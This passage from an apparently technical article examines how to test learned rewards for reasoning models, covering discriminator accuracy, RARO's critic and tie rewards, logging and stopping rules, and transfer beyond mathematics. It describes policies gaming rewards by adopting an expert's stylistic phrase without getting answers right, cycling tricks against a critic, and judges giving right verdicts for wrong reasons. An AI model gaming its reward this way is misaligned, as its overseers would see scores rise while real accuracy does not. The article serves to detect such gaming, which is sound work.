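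Limiting extreme rewards does not seem to help. Fanconi and colleagues tried five limits on the token rewards with Llama3.2-3B on GSM8K. Policy accuracy varied between 52% and 58% with no clear pattern, and was 58% with no limit. In the two-feature example, limiting scores to between −1 and +1 would make the problem worse, because right and wrong traces without the phrase would both score −1. The policy would then gain nothing from a right answer until it had learned to use the phrase.

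### Why a discriminator accuracy of 50% is ambiguous

A discriminator accuracy near 50% does not necessarily mean success, even though the best discriminator can only guess when the policy's traces match the expert's exactly. The next table shows what the best possible discriminator would do in the two-feature example if it were fully updated for each of four policies. The accuracies assume equal numbers of expert and policy traces.

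| Policy | Right answers | Traces with the phrase | Discriminator accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60% | 5% | 92.5% | −2.55 |
| Has learned only the phrase | 60% | 90% | 67.5% | −0.56 |
| Has learned only the mathematics | 95% | 5% | 92.5% | −1.99 |
| Has learned both | 95% | 90% | 50.0% | 0.00 |

Learning only the phrase moves the discriminator's accuracy more than halfway to 50% and removes most of the negative reward, while learning only the mathematics leaves the discriminator's accuracy unchanged. Someone who saw the discriminator's accuracy and the reward, but not the policy's accuracy, would wrongly prefer the policy that learned only the phrase. A discriminator that could not judge correctness at all would already be at 50% for that policy.

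An accuracy near 50% can also mean that the discriminator has trained too little or has forgotten what it learned, so Fanconi and colleagues treat it as a good sign only if the policy's accuracy also rises. If the discriminator's accuracy on their revised labels falls to 50%, it has failed, because the negatives always include corrupted expert traces, which a good discriminator should keep rejecting even when the policy is as good as the expert.

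### When the reward changes during training

RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), a method from Cai and colleagues, shows how much a reward can change during training. The same language model serves as both policy and critic, so every training step changes both. Two of the method's features are meant to keep the competition between the two roles stable.

The critic can declare a tie instead of picking which answer is the expert's. On DeepMath, it earns 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0 for choosing the policy's and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie earns more on average whenever the critic is less than 55% sure. The policy earns 0.6 for a tie and 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. After about 150 steps, the critic declared a tie around 70% of the time. The finished 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved only 41.3% of the test problems, so many of those ties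 probably involved a wrong answer, which still earned 0.6. Removing the tie option lowered accuracy to 38.6%, so the option helps on balance.

The other feature is a store of every answer the policy has written since training began. Half of the critic's training pairs come from this store and half from the current policy. Without the store, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks. As the critic learned to reject one, it stopped rejecting another, and the policy returned to that one. After about 300 steps, the critic's reward began to swing widely. Eventually the critic called every comparison a tie, and the policy stopped learning. Accuracy ended at 35.4%, about the same as the 35.7% from ordinary fine-tuning on the expert answers.

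The critic in that run changed so much between steps 200 and 300 that a test at step 200 would not have described the later critic. The store reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In poetry writing, where there is no right answer to keep the critic stable, both rewards oscillated even with the full method. Cai and colleagues warn that the critic may prefer very different answers at different steps. A test result therefore applies to one snapshot of the reward and policy, and the tester has to repeat the test as training goes on.

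### What to log and when to stop

In the published runs, the policy trained on the Qwen process reward collapsed within 100 steps, and RARO's critic was routinely declaring ties by about step 150. A check every 100 steps would come too late to catch the collapse, so every 20 to 25 steps is safer. Each check needs new traces from the current policy, on problems that neither the policy nor the discriminator trains on.

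| What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out problems | Flat or falling while the reward rises |
| Average reward from the current discriminator and from a frozen early copy | One rises while the other falls |
| Loss of score when the policy's correct traces are reworded | Grows from one check to the next |
| Score gap between correct and corrupted traces | Shrinks towards zero |
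| Length, share of unfinished traces, most common opening lines | Sudden change, or the same opening everywhere |
| Critic's tie rate and its accuracy on stored answers from each stage | Ties nearly every time, or old tricks work again |

The frozen copy is necessary because a discriminator's scores change meaning each time it is updated. In the two-feature example, the average reward from a perfectly updated discriminator cannot rise above zero, however good the policy becomes. A frozen copy scores every policy on the same scale, but it goes out of date as the policy's text becomes less like the text the copy was trained on.

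To estimate how much of a rise in reward is due to style, the tester should also reword traces from the untrained policy, which Tiwari and colleagues did not do. The share is then

(loss from rewording after training − loss from rewording before training) / total rise in reward.

If rewording had lowered the untrained policy's scores by 0.02 points, their 43% would become (0.169 − 0.02) / 0.395 = 38%.

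The tester should choose the stopping rule before training starts. With 500 held-out problems and one trace for each, an accuracy of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. A reasonable rule is to stop when the frozen copy's average reward has risen for three checks in a row while accuracy has stayed more than 4 points below its best value. The tester then returns to the policy and discriminator saved at that best value. If accuracy has not risen at all by then, going back will not help, and the reward needs repair. Because the rule uses the held-out problems to choose a policy, final accuracy must be measured on a separate set.

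## Does a pass on verifiable problems carry over to fields without verifiers?

Learned rewards are meant for work that no program can check, but the correlation test requires known answers. So researchers usually test on mathematics or exam questions and assume the result holds in other fields.

The other three tests depend less on an answer key. A lawyer can confirm that a paraphrase keeps every step of a legal argument, or that an inserted error breaks it, so a tester can repeat these tests in the new field, though this takes a specialist's time. The correlation test is much harder to replace because it uses many traces that the policy generated, and nobody has marked the mistakes in them.

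### What has to stay the same

A developer can apply an already trained reward to a new field, or reuse only the training method and learn a new reward from that field's experts. Either way, the earlier test results are informative only if the new field resembles the old one.

A pass on verifiable problems carries over only if the errors in the new field are similar. Most arithmetic mistakes produce a false statement, but a treatment plan can be dangerous even when every sentence in it is true, because it never mentions that the patient takes a blood thinner. The process reward models in *PRMBench* did worse on missing conditions than on false statements, so a reward could pass on arithmetic and still miss such omissions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, argues that a generic correctness reward cannot distinguish a lucky prediction from a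 sound one, and that rewards need parts built for the field, such as checks against clinical guidelines.

The expert's style also has to be similar in the new field. A reward that gives no points for "Let us take this step by step" may still give points for a legal scholar's footnotes and cautious phrasing. If the developer learns a new reward, the same training method can produce a much worse one when the expert's lead in accuracy over the policy is smaller. In the two-feature example, the phrase counts about twice as much as a right answer. If the expert in the new field is right only 75% of the time and the policy still 60%, a right answer is worth log 2, or 0.69 points, and the phrase counts more than seven times as much.

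Finally, the model behind the reward has to be competent in the new field. *MPBench* (2025) tests how well models identify errors in reasoning about text and images. Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct scored 32.7 on common sense and 29.3 on science, where guessing gives 25, but 24.3 on mathematics. Competence therefore has to be measured subject by subject. *VersaPRM* (2025) has a suitable design. It takes process reward models trained on mathematics and tests them on up to 150 questions in each of 14 MMLU-Pro subjects, including law, history and philosophy. That is enough questions to detect a collapse in one subject, but not a decline of a few points.

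Even two formal subjects may need different rewards. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that many hand-designed rewards for reasoning steps all failed, and that a plausible signal for linear algebra differed substantially from one for logical inference. *ContextPRM* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by training a process reward model to judge whether steps are coherent in context instead of whether each is correct. It reports higher accuracy in non-mathematical subjects. But a coherent argument can start from a false premise, so a reward for coherence needs its own test with inserted errors.

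### R-AIRL on three datasets

Fanconi and colleagues trained a separate reward on each of their three datasets, so their results show how well one training method carries over. The table gives each reward's AUROC and, in brackets, its calibration error in points.

| Reward | GSM8K | MedReason | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, sparse | 0.70 (8) | 0.77 (16) | 0.71 (17) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, interval | 0.70 (8) | 0.71 (10) | 0.68 (36) |
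| Qwen2.5-7B, dense | 0.71 (45) | 0.70 (16) | 0.60 (41) |
| Llama3.1-8B, sparse | 0.75 (2) | 0.82 (14) | 0.69 (10) |
| Llama3.1-8B, interval | 0.82 (9) | 0.85 (7) | 0.71 (40) |
| Llama3.1-8B, dense | 0.76 (27) | 0.86 (11) | 0.60 (51) |
| Qwen3-4B, sparse | 0.84 (7) | 0.74 (11) | 0.87 (10) |
| Qwen3-4B, interval | 0.78 (14) | 0.75 (3) | 0.84 (22) |
| Qwen3-4B, dense | 0.78 (7) | 0.73 (8) | 0.75 (19) |

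The dense reward for Llama3.1-8B varies most across datasets, scoring a wrong trace above a right one in 14% of pairs on MedReason, 24% on GSM8K and 40% on MMLU-Pro. No dataset is hardest for every reward, because the Llama rewards do best on MedReason, where the Qwen3-4B rewards do worst. Across the nine rewards, AUROC on GSM8K correlates at 0.64 with AUROC on MMLU-Pro and at 0.29 with AUROC on MedReason, but with so few points neither correlation is statistically significant.

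Lucky guesses explain only part of the low AUROC of 0.60 on MMLU-Pro. The Llama policy with the dense reward was right 37.9% of the time. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest from ten options, about 18% of its right answers were guesses. A reward that recognised sound reasoning perfectly would then have an AUROC of about 0.91.

Calibration varies even more, from 11 points on MedReason to 51 on MMLU-Pro for the same Llama reward, so a cutoff score chosen for one field may not suit another.

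Results vary with difficulty even within mathematics. On GSM8K, training Qwen3-4B against a learned reward gave up to 13.8 points more accuracy than fine-tuning it on the expert traces. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the advantage was at most 1.2 points, but every score was below 5%, which left little room for differences.

### Moving a finished reward to another dataset

In a second experiment, Fanconi and colleagues applied trained interval rewards to datasets not used in the rewards' training. They used the rewards to choose the best of 16 samples from Qwen2.5-7B models fine-tuned on the expert traces. The table shows the gain over a random pick in percentage points.

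| Reward model | Training data of the reward | GSM8K samples | MMLU-Pro samples | MedReason samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | GSM8K | +12.1 | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro | +7.7 | +4.4 | +10.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | MedReason | +12.1 | +4.4 | +11.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | +13.0 | about +9 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro | +8.8 | +1.9 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | MedReason | +13.0 | +1.9 | +5.8 |

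All 18 combinations improve accuracy, but six of them use a reward on its own dataset, so only 12 test transfer. The results for four of those 12 are probably copying errors. The gains reported for the MedReason rewards exactly match those for the GSM8K rewards on GSM8K samples and those for the MMLU-Pro rewards on MMLU-Pro samples. Different rewards are very unlikely to agree to a tenth of a point four times. The two largest transfer gains that the researchers highlight, 12.1 and 13.0 points, are among these four.

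The other eight gains range from 3.0 to 10.1 points, so some ability to rank traces carries over, but how much is hard to predict. On MedReason, the GSM8K reward gained about a quarter as much as the reward trained on MedReason when both were built on Llama, and nearly as much when both were built on Qwen3-4B. Both GSM8K rewards did better on MMLU-Pro than the rewards trained on it, perhaps because MMLU-Pro includes mathematics and science questions. A breakdown by subject would show whether the gain extends to law or history.

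Majority voting on samples from the same fine-tuned model gained 15.6 points on GSM8K and 7.5 on MMLU-Pro, more than the learned rewards gained in 11 of the 12 entries for those datasets. But voting requires short answers that can match, so it can't replace the rewards for essays.

The experiment provides little evidence about style, because all 16 candidates for a question came from one model trained on the expert traces, and a preference for the expert's style would affect them about equally. All three datasets also have checkable answers, and the rewards were trained with labels based on answer agreement. Fanconi and colleagues list the lack of open-ended tasks as a limitation.

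### Substitutes for an answer key

A specialist can plant errors in expert work, for example by taking a comparison of two investments and removing the adjustment for the greater volatility of one, so that the recommendation no longer follows. A second specialist should be able to identify the flawed version without being told which is the original. If the reward is lower for the flawed version in 80 of 100 such pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points. The test still needs harmless edits for comparison, as it does in arithmetic.

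Planting errors takes more judgement in an essay than in an examination answer. R-AIRL corrupts medical reasoning by making it support a wrong option, so the conclusion is always wrong. An essay has no list of wrong options, so the specialist has to decide what counts as an error, and the test will miss any kind of error the specialist does not think of.

Labelling a few hundred of the policy's own traces includes natural errors and restores a small version of the correlation test. Specialists make mistakes too. Suppose they judge pairs of traces and choose the wrong one in a share e of cases, independently of the reward. A reward that is right in a share a of cases then agrees with them in

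a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

of cases. If a is 85% and e is 10%, agreement is 78%, and the tester will underestimate the reward. But independence is doubtful. If polished prose sways the specialists as well as the reward, they will make the same mistakes, and agreement will overstate the reward's accuracy. Rewriting all the traces in one plain style before the specialists read them would reduce this risk.

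Many texts that a program cannot check as a whole contain individual claims that it can check. A report on the baker's business might state that sales rose from 40,000 to 46,000 euros, an increase of 15%, and recommend opening a second shop. A program can recompute the percentage and compare the sales with the accounts. The tester can change 15% to 25% and see whether the score falls. However, this tests the reward only on the part of the report that most resembles arithmetic. A reward could give a lower score for every wrong percentage and still give a high score for any confident recommendation, whether or not the sales figures support it.

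### Comparing a critic's reasons with human reasons

Some critics explain their verdicts in words, and a tester can compare these explanations with human ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, did this for 19 language models acting as judges. They started from a collection in which experts had compared two responses and explained their preference. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. The judges listed their own reasons, and another language model scored how well each reason matched a human point, from 0 to 1. Each reason could match only one point, so a vague reason could not earn credit for several. The measure, *rationale consistency*, is

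total matching score / number of human points,

averaged over all comparisons.

One task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The human expert preferred response B, partly because response A left out the game's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B, so an accuracy test would score them equally, but o3 matched three of the expert's four points and o3-mini none. o3-mini praised B's emoji and its heading, which labelled the advertisements as under 100 characters, but did not check their length.

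Across all comparisons, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. Wang and colleagues call reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", although their results can be explained without any intention to deceive.

They also trained judges. When the reward depended only on the verdict, rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons in which the judge praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. RARO's critic is also rewarded only for its verdict, so its reasons may deteriorate in the same way. Rewarding the reasons as well raised consistency to 0.37, but on creative writing, which the training data did not cover, consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25. Most of the improvement in reasons therefore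 did not carry over, although a language model trained against the judge rewarded for its reasons too scored 7 points higher on creative writing than one trained against the verdict-only judge.

This comparison would suit Cai and colleagues' critic, which writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Without that reasoning, it rated every pair a tie. R-AIRL's discriminators return only numbers, so there are no written reasons to compare.

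A stated reason may also have little to do with the verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded their judge only for its reasons, its verdicts began to contradict them. A tester can check the connection by fixing the fault the critic names. If the critic rejects many advertisements for omitting the product's name, adding the name should change some of its verdicts. If no verdicts change, the omission probably didn't decide them.

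### When style is part of the quality

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on poetry, where wording and layout are part of what the reward should measure. They took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's collection, had GPT-5 write a short request for each, and used the original poem as the expert's answer. GPT-5 also judged the results, preferring the 7-billion-parameter policy's poem to the human one in 25.0% of cases, compared with 5.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. This is a large improvement by GPT-5's judgment, but GPT-5's own stylistic preferences are unknown.

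The ordinary paraphrase test does not work for poems, since rewording a poem can ruin it. The tester first needs an agreed list of features that should not affect the score. One of the requests asks for a poem about a father leaving, in "intimate, sensory free verse". Changing straight quotation marks to curly ones or removing a line number left over from a website should not affect the score. Turning the free verse into rhyming couplets should lower it, because the request rules them out. If a request does not specify a form, the tester cannot assume that adding rhyme should lower the score or leave it unchanged.

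Several poets or editors could sort such features independently before anyone sees a score. The tester would then require the score to stay stable when features they all consider irrelevant change, and would report the effects of disputed features without calling them faults. Many features may be disputed, so a test restricted to agreed cases can leave out a large share of ordinary work. For their creative-writing comparisons, Wang and colleagues collected 350 examples with three annotators each and kept only 207 after removing those on which the annotators disagreed.

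RARO's knockout tournaments give a rare comparison between a verifiable and an unverifiable task. On both tasks, the critic chose among 16 answers from its own policy.

| Policy size | DeepMath accuracy, one answer → best of 16 | Poetry win rate, one poem → best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 41.6% → 53.6% | 7.8% → 8.2% |
| 3 billion | 47.5% → 57.9% | 17.2% → 21.9% |
| 7 billion | 57.8% → 68.4% | 25.0% → 25.0% |

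Selecting answers with the critic added 10 to 12 points in mathematics. In poetry, the win rate rose noticeably only for the middle-sized policy, and with 256 test poems that rise may be chance. The critics trained separately on each task, and poems by one policy may differ less in quality than its answers to a mathematics problem. GPT-5 and the critic may also judge poems by different criteria. Cai and colleagues also ask whether the swings in the poetry rewards reflect "multiple equally valid poetic styles" or harmful instability. Whatever the cause, a tester who had seen only the mathematics results would have expected the critic to help far more in choosing poems than it did.

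### How far to rely on verifiable proxies

One reason to test on verifiable problems is that thousands of checked answers cost far less than a few hundred specialist judgements. Another is that some faults appear in every field. A reward that scores a wrong calculation in the expert's style above a right one in another style is unlikely to track correctness any better in essays. Some evidence suggests that comparisons between models carry over too. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of judges by rationale consistency was similar in general tasks and creative writing, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The eight credible transfer gains between R-AIRL's datasets also suggest carry-over.

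A pass on verifiable problems may not carry over because those problems lack what makes the target field different. If a developer can't use answer agreement in that field, they have to train the new reward with a weaker method than the one that passed. Experts in the field also write differently, and the important errors may be omissions or poor judgement. Even among datasets with checkable answers, the AUROC of one model's dense reward ranged from 0.60 to 0.86.

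These arguments are compatible if failing on verifiable problems is stronger evidence than passing. Suppose half of all candidate rewards would work in the target field, and that 90% of those pass the tests on arithmetic, but so do 60% of the rest. A failure lowers the chance that a reward will work from 50% to 20%, while a pass raises it only to 60%. If the reward then passes a specialist test that 85% of good rewards and 25% of bad ones pass, and the two tests err independently, the chance rises to 84%. It therefore makes sense to reject rewards that fail on arithmetic and save the specialists' time for those that remain.
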